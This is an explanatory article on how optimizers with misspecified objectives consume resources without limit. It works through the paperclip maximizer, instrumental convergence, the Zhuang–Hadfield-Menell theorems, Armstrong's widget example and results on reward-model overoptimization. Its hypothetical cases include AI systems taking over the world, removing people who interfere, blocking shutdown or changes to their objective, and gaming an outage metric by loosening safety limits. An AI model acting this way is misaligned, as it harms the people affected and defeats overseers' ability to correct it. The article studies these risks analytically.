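# Runaway resource consumption by optimizers pursuing misspecified goals

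## What does it mean for an optimizer to run away with resources?

Runaway resource consumption is a failure in which a goal-directed system keeps spending energy, computing power, money or materials on its task long after the people affected would have stopped it. Some AI safety researchers fear that this could happen without any malfunction, because the system may be good at a task whose description didn't account for the resources it would use.

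The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes it destroying humanity as a side effect of "consuming resources essential to our survival". The same reasoning applies to much more ordinary machines, and an ordinary example makes the terms easier to learn.

### A delivery planner

A parcel company might buy software to plan its routes. Each morning the software compares possible plans for the day and picks the one with the lowest average delivery time. One plan might average 40 minutes a parcel and burn 200 litres of diesel across the fleet, while another averages 39 minutes and burns 350. The software picks the second plan every time, because its score measures only delivery time. After a year the company has quick deliveries, but also a very high fuel bill and many worn-out vans.

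This software is an *optimizer*, a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on an *objective*. The objective is the quantity the optimizer uses to rank outcomes, here delivery time. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer by what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer in this case is the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap. Planning algorithms are also optimizers, since they search for plans that do well on an objective.

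The company wanted quick deliveries without too much expense or damage, and speed was the part it could easily measure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, distinguish a true reward function *r\**, which expresses the designer's preferences among outcomes, from a proxy reward function *r̂*, which the system maximizes instead. A *proxy objective* is the goal the optimizer is actually given. It can be a crude count, such as the number of tests a piece of software passes, or something subtler, such as a model that engineers have fitted to human judgements. A proxy is a *misspecified goal* when it leaves out or distorts something its designers care about. *Omitted variables* are the features of the world that people care about but the proxy leaves out. For the delivery planner, these include fuel, wear on the vans and air quality along the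 route.

An incomplete objective can still be harmless. In a town where the quickest plan always burned the least diesel, the plan with the best speed score would also be the one the company wanted, and nobody would notice the omission. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore consider an objective defective if people would reject any of its top-scoring plans. The speed score is defective by this criterion because the 350-litre plan is a top-scoring plan that people would reject.

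The extra diesel is a *side effect*, a change the optimizer causes but neither aims at nor counts. Designers cannot easily rule out such effects one by one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a catalogue of ways machine learning systems could cause accidents, gives the example of a robot that might break a vase. A designer can subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything breakable. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may in effect give no weight to the rest. The paper also suggests that side effects will probably be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people prefer.

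An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools, in repeated steps, to work on a task. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. A route planner does one narrow job, but an agent in the delivery company's office might read the orders, query a map, book the vans, check on progress and then repeat these steps.

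Such an agent may not be an optimizer in the strict sense. Training shapes a model to score well, but the model, like the bottle cap, need not be searching for high scores when it runs. The argument about runaway consumption applies directly to systems like the planner, and to AI agents only to the extent that they behave like the planner.

### The argument in four premises

In general form, the planner's trouble becomes an argument:

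1. *Omission.* The objective leaves out things that people value.
2. *Shared resources.* The resources that serve those things also serve the objective.
3. *No stopping point.* Nothing in the objective marks a level of achievement, or of expense, at which to stop.
4. *Reach.* The optimizer can obtain and use the resources.

According to the argument, if all four hold, the optimizer will keep moving resources from the things people value into its objective for as long as there are resources within reach.

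The delivery company example meets each of the premises. The planner's score leaves out wages and clean air. The money that buys diesel could have paid the drivers. The score always rewards a faster delivery, so 38 minutes beats 39. The planner's orders also draw directly on the company's fuel account. If that account allows 500 litres a day, the planner's reach ends there and the company has a bad month. The argument becomes alarming only when reach grows, either because people connect the optimizer to more things or because it finds more ways of getting at them. The second possibility depends on *optimization pressure*, which means how hard and how widely the optimizer searches for high-scoring actions. A planner that also considers chartering helicopters has more ways to use excessive resources than one that only compares ten routes.

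In economics, the *marginal value* of a resource is how much one more unit adds to some total, which here is the objective. The third premise, that the optimizer has no stopping point, means that this marginal value stays above zero, or above any penalty the objective assigns to using the resource, no matter how much the optimizer has already used.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned reasoning of this kind into theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state, and the agent's score is a sum with one term per region:

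U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that nothing that happens there changes the score. By the theorem, every optimal strategy still extracts resources from region *i* if two conditions hold. First, some course of action there yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than went into making them. Second, the surplus makes possible a plan for the other regions that scores higher than any plan possible without it. Even if the agent cares slightly about region *i*, so that events there can change the score by at most Δuᵢ, it still extracts the resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds Δuᵢ.

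The two authors illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of *m* bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit permanently, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit somewhere else. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has a weight of zero and at least *m* bits elsewhere start as 0s, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the zero-weight region.

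Benson-Tilsen and Soares then suppose that people live in that region. They compare the bits to the energy on each square metre of land, which receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, another 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Their result concerns an agent that finds the best possible strategy, and they say it may have little bearing on what a real, limited algorithm would find.

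### Why more resources help with almost any goal

The premise about shared resources needs defending, since a planner that runs on diesel has no obvious use for wheat fields. The usual defence goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources, whatever their goals. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

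The standard example is a chess robot, because chess seems harmless. The goal of playing good chess doesn't mention computers or money, but the robot has a reason to acquire both. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that more computing power helps run the robot's algorithms, and money pays for books and tutors. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the original paper, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter. Nearly every goal needs some of each. Wheat fields, for example, provide land, sunlight and chemical energy, all of which an inventive enough delivery planner could use.

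The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea part of a broader thesis, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return is useful to people with all sorts of ambitions, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. Similarly, an agent's reason to acquire resources follows from its goal and circumstances, and doesn't require an appetite for them.

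It also has exceptions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, sets aside "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Bostrom adds that an agent without an easy way to acquire more resources may find them not worth the effort, and that competitors may already hold them if the agent arrives late. Sienicki and Sienicki consider what logic alone guarantees. If an agent keeps all its old options and gives up nothing to gain new ones, the best result it can attain cannot get worse, though it may not get better. In practice, acquisition takes time and can provoke other people into responding. Whether a resource is worth having therefore depends on what the agent must give up to get it and on the alternatives.

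Omohundro's reasoning implies that a rational system will use resources efficiently as well as acquire them. He predicts in the 2013 essay that such a system will try to get the most from every joule and will divide its resources so that the marginal value is the same in every use. Runaway consumption therefore doesn't require waste. A delivery planner could halve the diesel it needs for each minute saved, use all the leftover diesel to save more minutes, and still burn as much as before.

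### Resources without control

Writers on AI risk often count resources as a form of power. Tarsney does so because resources increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals, and in that sense a full fuel tank is power. Here, *power-seeking* has a narrower meaning: acting to gain or keep control over people, institutions or one's own shutdown. Only some of the methods in Omohundro's 2013 list of ways to get resources that others hold fit this definition, since the list runs from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. A planner that buys diesel at the pump until the town has none left consumes a disastrous amount without controlling anybody. It would be seeking power if it locked the dispatcher out of the off switch, even if it never burned another litre.

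The two can occur together, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where the agent trades with others only while trading brings in more than taking would. But they are separate claims and need separate evidence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) shows how easy it is to slip from one to the other. One claim is that something would help an agent reach its goals. A second is that the agent will pursue it, which doesn't follow, because the agent may have other goals too. Thorstad, for example, would find money useful for many projects but does not rob banks to get it. A third claim, by far the strongest, is that an agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

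The argument about runaway consumption doesn't need that last claim, since a system can take what people need without ever trying to rule them. It depends on the step from resources being useful to the system pursuing them. It also needs a premise about how much the system will pursue, which is that the objective has no stopping point.

### Three kinds of heavy spending

A large bill does not by itself reveal a runaway optimizer. Three quite different things can produce one.

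The four premises describe *maximizing without limit*. The objective can never be fully achieved, as in Bostrom's example of calculating decimal places of pi indefinitely, and each additional unit of resources advances it a little further. The delivery planner fits this pattern, since it is doing its job when it uses more resources to cut the time from 40 minutes to 39.

*Failing to stop* is different because the extra resources achieve almost nothing, even by the objective's own measure. The planner keeps recalculating routes all night after the last parcel has been delivered, or repeatedly sends a van to a closed road. In an AI agent this becomes a *runaway loop*, in which repeated steps keep consuming resources without progress or a stopping point. Deployed agents have already run up surprising bills this way. A faulty check for whether the task is finished can cause this even in a system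 without vast ambitions or competent search.

One of Bostrom's cases falls between these two. An agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips makes them, then spends more resources repeatedly checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check raises the probability that it has succeeded by less than the one before. But if checking uses up nothing that the agent's goal counts, and no other action scores higher, the agent never stops. From outside it would look like a stuck program, but unlike the van that keeps returning to the closed road, it has no bug for a programmer to fix. It is maximizing the probability that it has succeeded, which can always rise a little further.

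*Spending that the user wants* can be larger than either. A hospital needs a donor kidney across the country by noon and tells the company to ignore the cost. The planner sends three vans by three routes in case two of them break down, and burns more diesel on one small box than on a normal morning's parcels. The hospital would order the same again, even though someone looking only at the fuel gauge would think the planner was out of control. Wanted spending can still do harm through side effects, since people along the three routes breathe the exhaust and had no say. But a person weighed the cost and chose it, which never happened with the 350 litres.

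## Why would leaving something out of an objective push it to an extreme?

The delivery planner burned extra diesel because doing so made deliveries faster. That explains why it used too much, but not why an optimizer would go on to use everything. The usual source for the stronger claim is *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

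The sentence first appeared on Edge.org on 14 November 2014, among the replies to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier described the fear of an AI takeover as a kind of religious mythology. He thought the real danger was machinery that can do physical harm, such as a cheap assassination drone, and that it hardly matters whether teenagers or software send the drones out. Russell answered that a system can do harm without anyone intending it, simply by making very good decisions for an objective that leaves something out.

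Russell gave no proof, and he qualified the claim with "often" and "unconstrained". A small example shows that both qualifications are important.

### A factory, a town and 100 units of water

A factory and a town share 100 units of water a day. An optimizer divides the water, and its objective counts only the factory's output. If every unit of water yields one unit of output, the factory gets all 100.

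The factory gets all the water even with diminishing returns. Suppose that output rises only with the square root of the water, so that 25 units of water yield an output of 5 and 100 units yield 10. The first unit adds 1 to output, and the hundredth adds about 0.05. The factory still gets all 100 units, because that small gain counts toward the objective, while a unit left in the town adds nothing to it, even if the town needs that unit to survive.

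An official could add a rule that reserves 20 units for the town. The town then gets exactly 20, because every unit above the reserve still adds something to output. If the town needs 30, it is still 10 short.

Alternatively, the official could put the town into the objective and give its water the same square-root value. If *w* is the factory's share, the optimizer now maximizes

√w + √(100 − w)

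and the answer is 50 units each. Moving one more unit in either direction would cost the loser more than it gave the winner. The total is about 14.1, compared with 10 when the factory takes everything.

Including the town in the objective works only if its water has enough weight. If the official had instead given the town a flat 0.04 points per unit, the hundredth unit would be worth 0.05 to the factory and 0.04 to the town, so the factory would again get all the water.

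The objective also omits the opening hours of the town's library, but these use no water and don't affect output, so the optimizer has no reason to change them. The optimizer may even preserve an omitted variable because it helps the objective. If the factory's workers live in the town and need 10 units of water to be fit for work, the optimizer will leave them those 10 units for the sake of output. An omitted variable gets pushed to an extreme when it competes with the objective for something scarce, so Russell was right to qualify his claim with "often".

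### The general model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expressed the claim mathematically. They first presented the work in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

The model describes the world by *L* numbers, one for each feature that people care about. People's true utility *U* rises with each number. A constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 limits which states *s* are possible, and *C* also rises with each number, so in effect all the features draw on one shared budget. Each feature also has a minimum value.

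People give the optimizer a proxy that covers only *J* of the *L* features. The optimizer changes the world gradually, always staying within the constraint, and in the long run the proxy score approaches its maximum, or grows without limit if it has none. The model assumes nothing else about how the optimizer works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks content and has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four values. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the values cannot total more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the optimizer works, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two features the designers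 choose.

The formulas also show that optimizing the proxy makes the website worse, but not catastrophically so. The best possible ranking scores 5 on every feature, for a total of 20. The ranking with the highest proxy score gets about 7.1 on each of the two features in the proxy and 0 on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

Under the paper's first theorem, if the optimizer ever settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor. Otherwise the optimizer could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and point out that the final state need not be bad. For example, a town could live comfortably with its water reserve at the floor if that floor were generous.

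### When the harm has no limit

Their second theorem says when optimizing an incomplete proxy will eventually make people arbitrarily worse off. It has two conditions.

The first concerns what people would tolerate. For any level of utility *u*, the set of possible states in which people have at least that much must be *compact*, which means roughly that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Loosely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable.

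The condition excludes preferences like those of a town that would always accept one unit of factory output in exchange for one unit of water, however little water it had left. An optimizer could keep draining the town's water forever without making it worse off, because the added output would always make up for the lost water.

The second condition is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough to make things very bad before it reaches its minimum.

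The proof begins with a level of utility *u* that people would regard as terrible. Compactness guarantees that among the possible states with at least that much utility, there is one with the highest proxy score, the best tolerable state. Taking a little away from an omitted feature in that state leaves the proxy score unchanged but frees some of the shared budget. Spending it on a feature in the proxy gives a possible state that scores higher than every tolerable state. An optimizer heading for the highest possible score must therefore eventually pass the best tolerable score, and any state that scores higher than that has utility below *u*. The same reasoning works for any *u*, however low, provided the floor is low enough.

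The first condition is also necessary. For cases where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path for the optimizer to follow. Along that path, the proxy score rises as high as it can while people's utility keeps returning to at least *u*.

Ordinary preferences can easily meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

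This is the extra utility people get when a little more of the shared budget goes to feature *i*. The condition holds if three things are true:

- Each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows, and eventually falls towards zero.
- Utility and the constraint are both sums with a separate term for each feature.
- Every extra unit of a feature uses up at least some fixed amount of the budget.

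The first of these amounts to diminishing returns in what people value, or to each additional unit of it taking more resources to provide. Diminishing returns in the *proxy* give no protection in this model. The theorem applies to any continuous proxy that always increases with the features it includes, even if the increase is small. The factory, for example, took the hundredth unit of water for a gain of 0.05.

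A town's water cannot fall below zero, so the town cannot lose an unlimited amount of it. The practical version of the theorem deals with a limited floor and a particular disaster. If *u* is the level of utility at which the town dies, the optimizer can reach *u* only if the floor on the town's water is low enough. For something like drinking water or breathable air, a floor of zero is easily low enough.

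The theorem also shows only that the harm comes eventually. Suppose the factory starts with 10 units of water and the town with 90, and that people value each share at the square root of its units. The total value is about 12.6. As the optimizer moves water to the factory, the total rises to 14.1 at an even split, then falls back to 12.6 when the factory has 90 units and to 10 when it has all 100. Somebody who checked only before the even split would conclude that the objective was a good one.

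### Changing the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive several remedies, one of which is based on that early improvement. All of the remedies need extra assumptions, including that utility has no increasing returns.

The simplest remedy is to hold every omitted feature at its starting level. If the proxy is the true utility function with the omitted features fixed at those levels, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But nobody can list all of those features. Penalties for large impacts on the world are an attempt to get the same effect without a list. The remedy can also leave the optimizer little room to act. If the factory and the town already use all 100 units, the factory's share cannot grow while the town's is held constant.

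The other remedy is to let people check the state of the world at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimizer off. This is not enough by itself, because an optimizer might destroy an enormous amount of some omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone looks. Against the worst possible optimizer, the best outcome people can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching it off immediately.

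Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimizer is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't destroy things for no benefit. If it takes water from the town, all of that water goes into output. They then prove that people can choose a proxy that helps for a while if they include the *J* features with the highest sensitivity, those where a little more of the budget would currently do the most good. Near the starting point, any gain in this proxy is a gain in true utility. When the optimizer has moved too far for that to hold, people choose a new proxy.

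With 10 units in the factory and 90 in the town, output is the right proxy. At an even split the two sensitivities are equal, and it's time to stop. An overseer who checks after every 5 units will catch this point, but one who next checks when the factory has 95 units will find the town worse off and the total value lower than at the start. In a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell makes the general point that people who can update a proxy fast enough can use it for "local directions of improvement" without relying on it to define what they want in the long run.

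Combining the two remedies works even better. At each step, the proxy contains the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimizer holds everything else constant. This process converges on the best possible state, but it depends on the assumptions of both remedies.

The assumption of efficiency is stronger than it looks. Suppose the factory can choose between two equally productive processes, and one of them poisons the river. An efficient optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense picks the clean one, but an optimizer whose objective gives the river no weight has no reason to prefer either. The remedy also requires people to act faster than the optimizer changes the world, and it requires the optimizer not to seek power by interfering when they change its objective.

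### A complete list with the wrong weights

A designer might try to avoid this by listing every feature that people care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which discusses when maximizing a proxy is harmful, the philosopher Sven Neth examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Neth finds the model insightful but too narrow in the proxies it considers. A proxy could respond to every feature and still be simpler than what people value.

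Cross and colleagues study proxies of this kind. In one of their models, the true utility and the proxy both rise with every feature and differ only in how they trade features off. The advantage of such a proxy is that optimizing it always leads towards the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can improve unless another gets worse. An optimizer with this proxy would poison the river only if doing so improved another feature.

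But some points on the frontier can be very bad. Cross and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. If it buys more expensive ingredients, it serves fewer but better meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and its customers are as dissatisfied as they can be. Cross and colleagues prove that an optimizer can be led to any point on the frontier, however little people value it, by some proxy that always rewards both meals and satisfaction. The flat 0.04 points for the town's water had the same effect.

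This result shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one, which would require knowing the probabilities of different proxies. It also shows that leaving something out of an objective isn't the only way to push it to an extreme, and that giving it a very low weight can be just as bad.

### Steering towards ordinary values

Most instructions don't call for as much of something as possible. A manager who orders 15 widgets wants 15. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raises this difficulty for Russell's claim. He imagines an AI with five ways to make widgets. The conventional method makes 10, an efficient one makes 15, and an innovative one makes 30. Dominating the world's widget industry would yield 10,000, and taking over the world would yield 10⁶⁰. An AI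 that wants as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the world. If it wants 15, or between 20 and 30, it can apparently do its job and leave the rest of the world more or less as it was.

Armstrong then argues that an ordinary target can be dangerous too. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets, so that any miss costs points. Production varies for reasons the AI doesn't fully control. Its expected score is

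−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

where E(v) is average production and var(v) is the variance, a measure of how widely production scatters around that average. The AI can bring the second term to zero by doing ordinary work that averages 15 widgets. The first term still rewards it for making production more predictable, and it can always try to make the variance smaller. The variance is now the variable heading for an extreme. Armstrong suggests that the AI might build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove people who could get in its way. Other scoring rules that peak at 15 have a similar effect, because they also penalize spread.

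The factory could end up like Bostrom's agent that endlessly recounts its 32 paperclips. An output target of 5 needs only 25 units of water, which leaves 75 for the town. But if the supply varies with the rain, the optimizer has a reason to fill a reservoir, and then a second one in case the first leaks.

Armstrong's reply works, though the pressure it describes is much weaker than the pressure on a maximizer. If production averages 15 with a variance of 4, perfect reliability improves the score by only 4 points. Cutting the variance from 4 to 1 gains 3 points, while cutting it from 0.01 to zero gains a hundredth of a point. The optimizer keeps going because the objective includes no penalty for using resources. Even a small penalty would stop it well before it reached the last reservoir. Armstrong's list also mixes resource consumption, such as the excess capacity, with power-seeking, such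 as removing people who might interfere.

### An uncertain world

The factory's optimizer knew exactly what every unit of water would do. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of knowledge makes extreme plans attractive, and that no real agent has it. A very intelligent paperclip maximizer might be able to use the whole solar system for paperclips, but it would have reasons to wait. Undiscovered physics could make the plan a poor one, or a distant adversary might notice the energy output and destroy it. The essay predicts that many intelligent agents would concentrate on learning first, make paperclips only with resources they could safely spare, and avoid anything they couldn't undo.

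Readers of the essay objected that learning also takes resources. One pointed out that a much better telescope might need a good part of the Earth's materials, and that getting them would also help the agent prepare for whatever the telescope found. Another said the essay never considers whether the search for information could push things to extremes. A third noted that complete control of the Earth is a modest step on a cosmic scale, and that an agent could take control without killing anyone and decide about the rest later.

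The author replied that textbook optimization lets you set the variables to any values in any order, whereas some changes in the real world can't be undone. If a black hole swallowed the Earth, no later decision could restore it. An agent that doesn't yet know which states are good should therefore explore carefully and keep its options open. The author also suspects that irreversible states are more common at extreme values, but calls this the most speculative part of the argument.

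Irreversibility does give even a badly designed optimizer a reason to go slowly, which gives people more time to change its objective. But this caution protects whatever the agent may need later, which can be very different from what people need. An optimizer unsure whether the factory will someday need the town's workers might leave enough water for a few families and take the rest. Even in the essay's account, an AI could store human DNA and so treat the loss of humanity as reversible, and it would eventually mass-produce paperclips.

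Uncertainty can also increase consumption. A factory operator who can't predict the next drought has more reason to fill reservoirs than one with a perfect forecast. A cautious optimizer may leave more of the world untouched at first, or it may stockpile more of it, depending on which protects it from bad outcomes with less sacrifice.

### What the claim requires

Russell's claim relies on much the same four premises as the argument about runaway consumption, but each needs some adjustment.

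- *Omission* is sufficient but not necessary. An objective can include something and still give it too little weight to save it.
- *Shared resources* must involve real competition. The omitted variable has to use something scarce that would raise the score, and no rule or dependence, such as the factory's need for workers, can be keeping it at a safe level.
- *No stopping point* includes objectives with modest targets, if the optimizer can always spend more on making sure of them and the objective assigns no cost to doing so.
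- *Reach* depends on time as well as ability. The optimizer has to find the extreme plan and carry it out before people change the objective. Weak optimizers may never get that far, and Marklund and colleagues prove that with tight enough limits on an agent's capabilities, a flawed proxy can still leave people better off.

These conditions are enough to push a variable to an extreme. The result is a disaster only if that extreme is terrible for the people affected and what the optimizer produces doesn't make up for it. If the town has a good well of its own, for example, it will survive even if the factory takes the whole river.

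## Does a stronger optimizer do more harm with the same faulty objective?

The factory's optimizer did harm by continuing for too long, but an optimizer can also do harm by searching better. For example, a delivery-planning program might find that parcels arrive soonest if the vans drive on the pavement.

People who worry that stronger optimizers do more harm often cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It leaves open how much harm follows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* version, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a *strong* version, in which it harms that goal.

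The argument about runaway consumption depends on real results getting worse as the optimizer gets stronger, and errors in the measure don't always cause that. Suppose drivers record their delivery times carelessly, and the planner picks the plan with the best recorded time. Part of that plan's lead will be luck. Gao and colleagues calculate how much when the true values and the errors are independent and follow bell curves. If the two vary equally, a plan that looks 10 minutes faster than average is really about 5 minutes faster. A planner that searches harder still finds better plans, although they are slower than their recorded times suggest.

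### Doing nothing and doing the wrong thing well

Marklund and colleagues try to prove that stronger optimizers do more harm with the same faulty objective. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy objective in advance, and the agent knows its environment well enough to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected score on that proxy. They compare the result with two baselines.

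The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best an agent can expect to achieve with no information about its environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie on the floor, which would be useless but would leave the world to go on as before.

The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best that people can expect from a highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective that reflects nothing about their preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximize the score that an untrained network gives to its camera images. It would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

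Marklund and colleagues consider cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, between the two. They therefore assume, but don't prove, that pursuing a random goal competently is much worse than doing nothing.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

Their first theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain if the agent's results are to reach the threshold on average:

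I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

- I(r\*; r̂) is the *mutual information* between the true reward function and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what people want. The designer has to supply at least this many.
- p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.
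- D is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability V† to one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results of optimizing an arbitrary objective.

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple example in which every outcome is either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0). Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe and that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Almost all random policies are safe because they achieve so little. The designer wants the optimizer to produce a safe outcome 90% of the time.

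The optimizer will pick whichever attainable outcome has the highest proxy score, but the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. It is as if someone had sorted all the outcomes at random into a million groups and only one group will turn out to be available. The proxy therefore needs a safe outcome at the top of about 90% of the groups. For one group, this takes

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

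and for a million groups it takes 8.5 million bits. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million such comparisons.

That is a lot of comparisons, but only about a megabyte of data. If the attainability were one in a trillion, the proxy would need about a terabyte. The theorem shows how the bits multiply, but whether the total is feasible depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

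Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficient contingency plan is out of reach for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This probably overestimates the information needed, because describing an outcome completely takes far more information than picking out a safe one, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to identify one, however long its description.

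### If preferences generalize

The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, which isn't true of people's preferences. Under this assumption, knowing that one blackout is bad would be no evidence that the next one is bad too.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same value, but the values of different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of a cell, the chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in it. If the agent could reach the most attainable cell half the time, the toy case would need 17 bits instead of 8.5 million.

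Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either everything in a cell is attainable or nothing is, and sorting the outcomes doesn't help at all. This is plausible for a narrow cell, such as one containing two futures of a power grid that differ by one log entry. It is much less plausible for a cell as broad as "the lights stay on", which a capable agent could nearly always find some way to achieve.

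They leave other kinds of generalization to future work, and this is the largest gap in the argument. A language model that has learned from human writing that people want to stay alive doesn't need to be taught separately that each way of dying is bad. Whatever it has learned about human preferences counts towards the bits that the theorem requires. But an optimizer looks for the outcomes with the highest proxy scores, and the model may misjudge those even if it judges ordinary outcomes well. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent scored on how few outages a power grid has. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, at the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

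### A little optimization

The same paper has a more encouraging theorem, which the three authors call Goldilocks' law. It concerns an agent that starts from a *base policy*, P₀, which chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent then adopts the mixture of policies, P, that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

The number λ is the optimization pressure. When it is close to zero, the agent stays close to the base policy, and as it grows, the agent approaches full optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero will give a better result than V₀. This requires only that some of the uninformed policies may really be better than others. Even a crude proxy can then shift a little probability towards the better ones. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right λ or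 to predict how large the gain will be.

Developers of language models already limit optimization in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence from the model's starting version, which is called *regularization towards a base policy*. They can also stop training early.

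### Over-optimized reward models

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization pressure increases. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against the proxies using both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

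With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the formula puts it back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

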